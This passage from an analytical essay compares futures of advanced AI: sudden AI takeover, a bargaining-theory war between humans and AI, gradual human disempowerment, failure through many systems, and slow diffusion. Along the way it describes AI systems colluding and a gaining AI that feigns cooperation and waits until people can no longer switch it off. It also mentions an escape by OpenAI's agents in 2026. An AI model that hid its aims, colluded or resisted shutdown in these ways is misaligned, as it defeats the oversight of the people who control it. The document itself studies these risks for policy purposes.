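There is some evidence for the first three assumptions. For example, people who supervise automated systems often defer to them even when the systems are wrong, and researchers have seen early signs that language models can collude. Pavel and colleagues find the last assumption hard to assess and do not try to explain how such a coup would work. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the scenario's overall chance would be 41%, and if each had a 50% chance, it would be 6%. Fairly modest disagreements about each assumption can therefore produce very different estimates of the scenario's likelihood.

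Both rivals would lose in an AI takeover, so they have a strong reason to prevent one together, but only if they recognize the danger in time. In RAND's scenario The Corked Bottle, a treaty follows a frightening accident. A system that hid its aims until it could win might give no such warning. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was much milder than the accident RAND imagined. Two months later, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, but not on limits to development.

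### Would people and AI go to war?

People and AI might be more evenly matched in a conflict. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining theory to AI systems that have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity.

War is wasteful for both sides here too. If each has an even chance of winning and fighting would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, each can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources by fighting. Both would do better under any division that gives each side more than 0.4. Goldstein thinks they might still fail to agree, for three reasons.

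First, people and AI systems may disagree about who would win. Test scores are a poor guide to an AI system's military strength, nobody has fought such a war, and people understand little of how AI systems reach decisions. AI systems might also analyse the evidence in ways that people do not, and many people may find it hard to take AI seriously as an opponent. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. People certain of victory would then demand 0.8 of the total, while AI systems that thought the odds were even would demand 0.4. These demands add up to 1.2, so no deal is possible. A settlement exists only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 125% or less.

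The second reason is that the balance of power can shift. AI systems keep improving, sometimes abruptly, so people may fear that any deal will soon be out of date. Some compromises would make this worse by changing what each side can demand next. For example, AI systems would grow stronger if people let them improve themselves, and weaker if the systems accepted an off-switch.

The third is that the two sides may lack obvious places to stop. Human enemies have often limited wars by sparing cities or stopping at a river, because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human ones. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a coordination game. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each should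 hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, and that trust is hard to build without shared customs.

The argument usefully corrects the idea that conflicting goals must lead to war or that shared losses must prevent it. But it shows only that war between people and AI could be more likely than war between otherwise similar human rivals, not that it is likely. As *War Is in the Error Term* argues, rivals can face all of Fearon's problems and still stay at peace.

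Timing is another difficulty. Goldstein accepts that the model does not apply to AI far stronger than humanity, which would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The model also does not apply to AI weak enough for people to switch off. If AI improves very quickly, it may spend little time between these two limits. While people can still switch it off, an AI system that is gaining power would do best to seem cooperative and wait, so the period before a conflict might look much like successful control.

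People also have advantages over AI that they lack over a foreign army. They can copy an AI system, test it and study its workings, though the tests may mislead them. But humanity is divided, while the model treats it as a single player. A government that was losing to its rivals might make a separate deal with AI systems, which would weaken the shared danger that could otherwise unite states.

Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI, limits on how fast it improves, and property and contract rights that would let AI systems gain from peaceful trade. He also suggests giving them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that humans and AI systems would have a border to respect. Some of the remedies conflict. He proposes making AI systems think more like people, which would help them and humans understand each other, but also making them very different from one another, which would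 make it harder for them to unite. Greater variety among them may also make it harder to know whom to bargain with.

### A gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without a fight, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 and called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit's later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, summarises the main argument that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they depend on people, and that this incentive weakens once AI does the useful thinking.

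People's loss of leverage could help a dictator, but it could also leave nobody in charge. In this second scenario, companies replace workers and then managers, AI produces most of the culture that shapes what people want, and governments run well without needing citizens' taxes or consent. People might remain numerous and comfortable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines them as permanently disempowered if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to get it back.

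Competition puts pressure on companies and governments to let AI make decisions. Of two equally large companies, one might wait for people to approve important decisions and grow by 10% a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the second would be almost six times as large. The same could happen to countries, and a government might hand decisions to AI because it fears a rival that already has.

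People could begin to lose control while they still seem to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, a growing share of important work could diverge from what people want.

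In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has also written about coups, guesses that this kind of outcome is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since a well-aligned system might be wiser and less selfish than the people it replaced. He also suggests that people might be able to fix problems as they appear.

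Much of this disagreement is about whom AI systems would obey. If each system serves a particular person, shareholders and presidents can ask their systems whether they are losing power and tell them to prevent it. Some people would then stay in control, though perhaps very few. If the systems instead serve institutional goals, such as a company's growth or a state's security, even the people at the top may be unable to change what the systems do together, however well each one is controlled.

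In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. They describe changes that reinforce each other but hardly mention strikes, political movements or governments that reverse course. History gives this objection some support. The British state still acts in the name of a king who has little power. This looks like gradual disempowerment, but Parliament won much of the monarchy's power through civil war and revolution. However, those who resisted the kings could raise armies and withhold taxes, and people might have less to resist with once AI has taken over their work.

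A slow loss of control is hard to address through international agreements because every country shares the danger but none has an obvious moment to act. States could promise to keep people in charge of certain decisions, as Trump and Xi did for military ones. Such promises mean less if the officials who sign them only approve what AI recommends.

### Failure through many systems

The Wild Frontier describes a world without central control of AGI. Because AGI is cheap or thieves have stolen the models, thousands of companies, states and criminals use it for their own purposes. Careful developers try to control their systems, but others take more risks. Many tasks are too complicated for people to check, so some systems malfunction badly before anyone notices.

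Control can fail even if no single system is very dangerous. Suppose each operator has a 0.1% chance of causing a major accident in a given year. With ten independent operators, the chance of at least one accident is about 1%, but with a thousand it is 63%. Systems that are harmless alone can also cause harm together, as when several agents each carry out a legal part of an illegal plan.

The United States and China would share this danger, and they might find it easier to work together against criminals than to limit each other. But an agreement between them would bind only a small fraction of the operators. To make it work, they would have to police everyone else, which would be hard once anyone could download powerful models.

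### If AI spreads slowly

All these futures assume that AI transforms the world quickly or deeply enough to overwhelm existing institutions. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts superintelligence with "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is impressive at some tasks, poor at others, and limited in how far it can progress, at least for a while. If AI is bounded and jagged, a small lead is less likely to be decisive, and countries would have time to adapt through ordinary laws, courts and treaties. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for putting resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy, which would suit such a world.

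*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the opposite worry with a scenario in which a century of progress happens in ten years. At that pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. Technology could speed up while people still needed to sleep, hold meetings and wait for elections. Even during the Covid pandemic, American regulators held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results were announced.

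The evidence from 2026 gives little support to the idea that AI has reached its limits. In August, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) described progress as steady, and OpenAI's perplexity figures also suggest steady progress.

AI can improve quickly but spread slowly. Pavel and colleagues cite an estimate that AI assisted with half an hour to three hours of work a week in many American jobs. That is far from replacing workers, but the estimate dates from early 2025 at the latest, so it predates today's agents. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department also suggests that contracts and lawsuits can slow the use of AI in the most sensitive areas, although the department quickly found another supplier.

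Institutions responded within five months of the July escape, but mostly with voluntary or vague measures, such as the incident channel, the White House Accord and outside assessors at two companies. That pace might be fast enough if dangerous abilities take years to develop, but would be far too slow if they take weeks.

Slow progress would not guarantee a calm transition either. Jedlička points out that people react to what they expect, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank. Fear of superintelligence could cause unrest, harsh laws or a confrontation between states long before anyone built it. In Predd and colleagues' exercises, the more aggressive responses would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

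### The assumptions compared

The table gives a typical version of each future.

| Future | Speed of progress | Size of the lead | Who can be bound | Do rivals share the danger? | Cooperation assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state dominates | Fast | A year or more | Weaker states, but hardly the leader | No, they fear the leader | Between the leader's government and companies |
| Rivals each control AI | Moderate or fast | Small | Both rivals | Partly, through war and accidents | Strong among allies, weak between rivals |
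| Authority is shared | Slow enough to build an institution | Small between members | All members | Yes, at least at first | Strong between rivals |
| A treaty halts AI | Slow enough for a warning | Small | The few states able to build it | Yes | A treaty, with some cheating |
| War halts AI | Fast, or feared to be | Large, or feared to be | Nobody reliably | No, the weaker state fears decline | None between rivals |
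| A small group seizes power | Fast | Large within one country | Leaders, but only before the coup | Partly, if a coup could spread abroad | Little, since AI replaces supporters |
| AI takes over suddenly | Very fast | Large for one AI, smaller if many collude | Developers, but only beforehand | Yes, if they see it coming | Among AI systems, unless one can win alone |
| People and AI go to war | Uneven, with jumps | Neither side is far stronger | Neither side reliably | Yes, unless some states side with AI | Enough among AI systems to fight |
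| People lose influence gradually | Slow or fast | None needed | States, while people still run them | Yes, but it is easy to ignore | Too little to resist competition |
| Many systems cause failure | Fast, with rapid spread | Small | Only some operators | Yes | Too little to stop the spread |
| AI spreads slowly | Slow or limited | Small or brief | Existing states and companies | Partly, through accidents and misuse | Ordinary laws and diplomacy |

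If people lose control of advanced AI, the danger is most widely shared, but fewer people or institutions can ensure that promises are kept. If people keep control, states are better able to make binding commitments but have more reason to fear one another. A shared halt to AI development avoids part of this problem because governments agree to it while they can still control the AI they have.

### When one remedy makes another danger worse

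The clearest conflict is between reducing competition among AI projects and preventing a concentration of power. Merging the projects into one removes some of the pressure to cut corners and leaves fewer systems that could escape. But it gives the people in charge far more power than any of them had before. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

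Better methods for controlling AI can change whether one project or several would be safer. Suppose every project has a 5% chance of losing control, and the chance that someone seizes power is 15% with one project and 3% with five. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 19% with one project and 25% with five, so a single project is safer. If better methods cut each project's chance of losing control to 1%, the chance of at least one disaster falls to about 16% with one project and 8% with five, so five projects are safer. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who doubt that AI can be controlled often favour central projects more than people who mainly fear dictators do.

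It also matters who merges with whom. Combining all US AI companies into one secret programme would end the race between them, but it might convince China that the United States was seeking dominance. A joint project between the two countries would avoid that, but it would be harder to agree on and even more valuable to anyone who seized control of it.

Export controls involve a similar trade-off. By keeping advanced chips scarce, they make The Wild Frontier less likely and reduce the number of parties a treaty would need to include. They could also make Mushroom Cloud Computing more likely, because a country that cannot buy the chips it needs may conclude that its position will only get worse.

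Keeping people in important jobs protects against both coups and gradual disempowerment, but a country that does this alone may fall behind. That makes it a good subject for a treaty, since each side could accept slower decisions if the other did too. But compliance is hard to verify, as the Shenzhen promise about military decisions shows.

Giving AI systems property and the right to make contracts might make war with them less likely, as Goldstein hopes. It might also speed up people's loss of economic influence, because the systems could save, invest and eventually own much of what people depend on. Someone who expects violent conflict may think that risk is worth taking, but those who fear a gradual loss of influence may think these rights would cause it.
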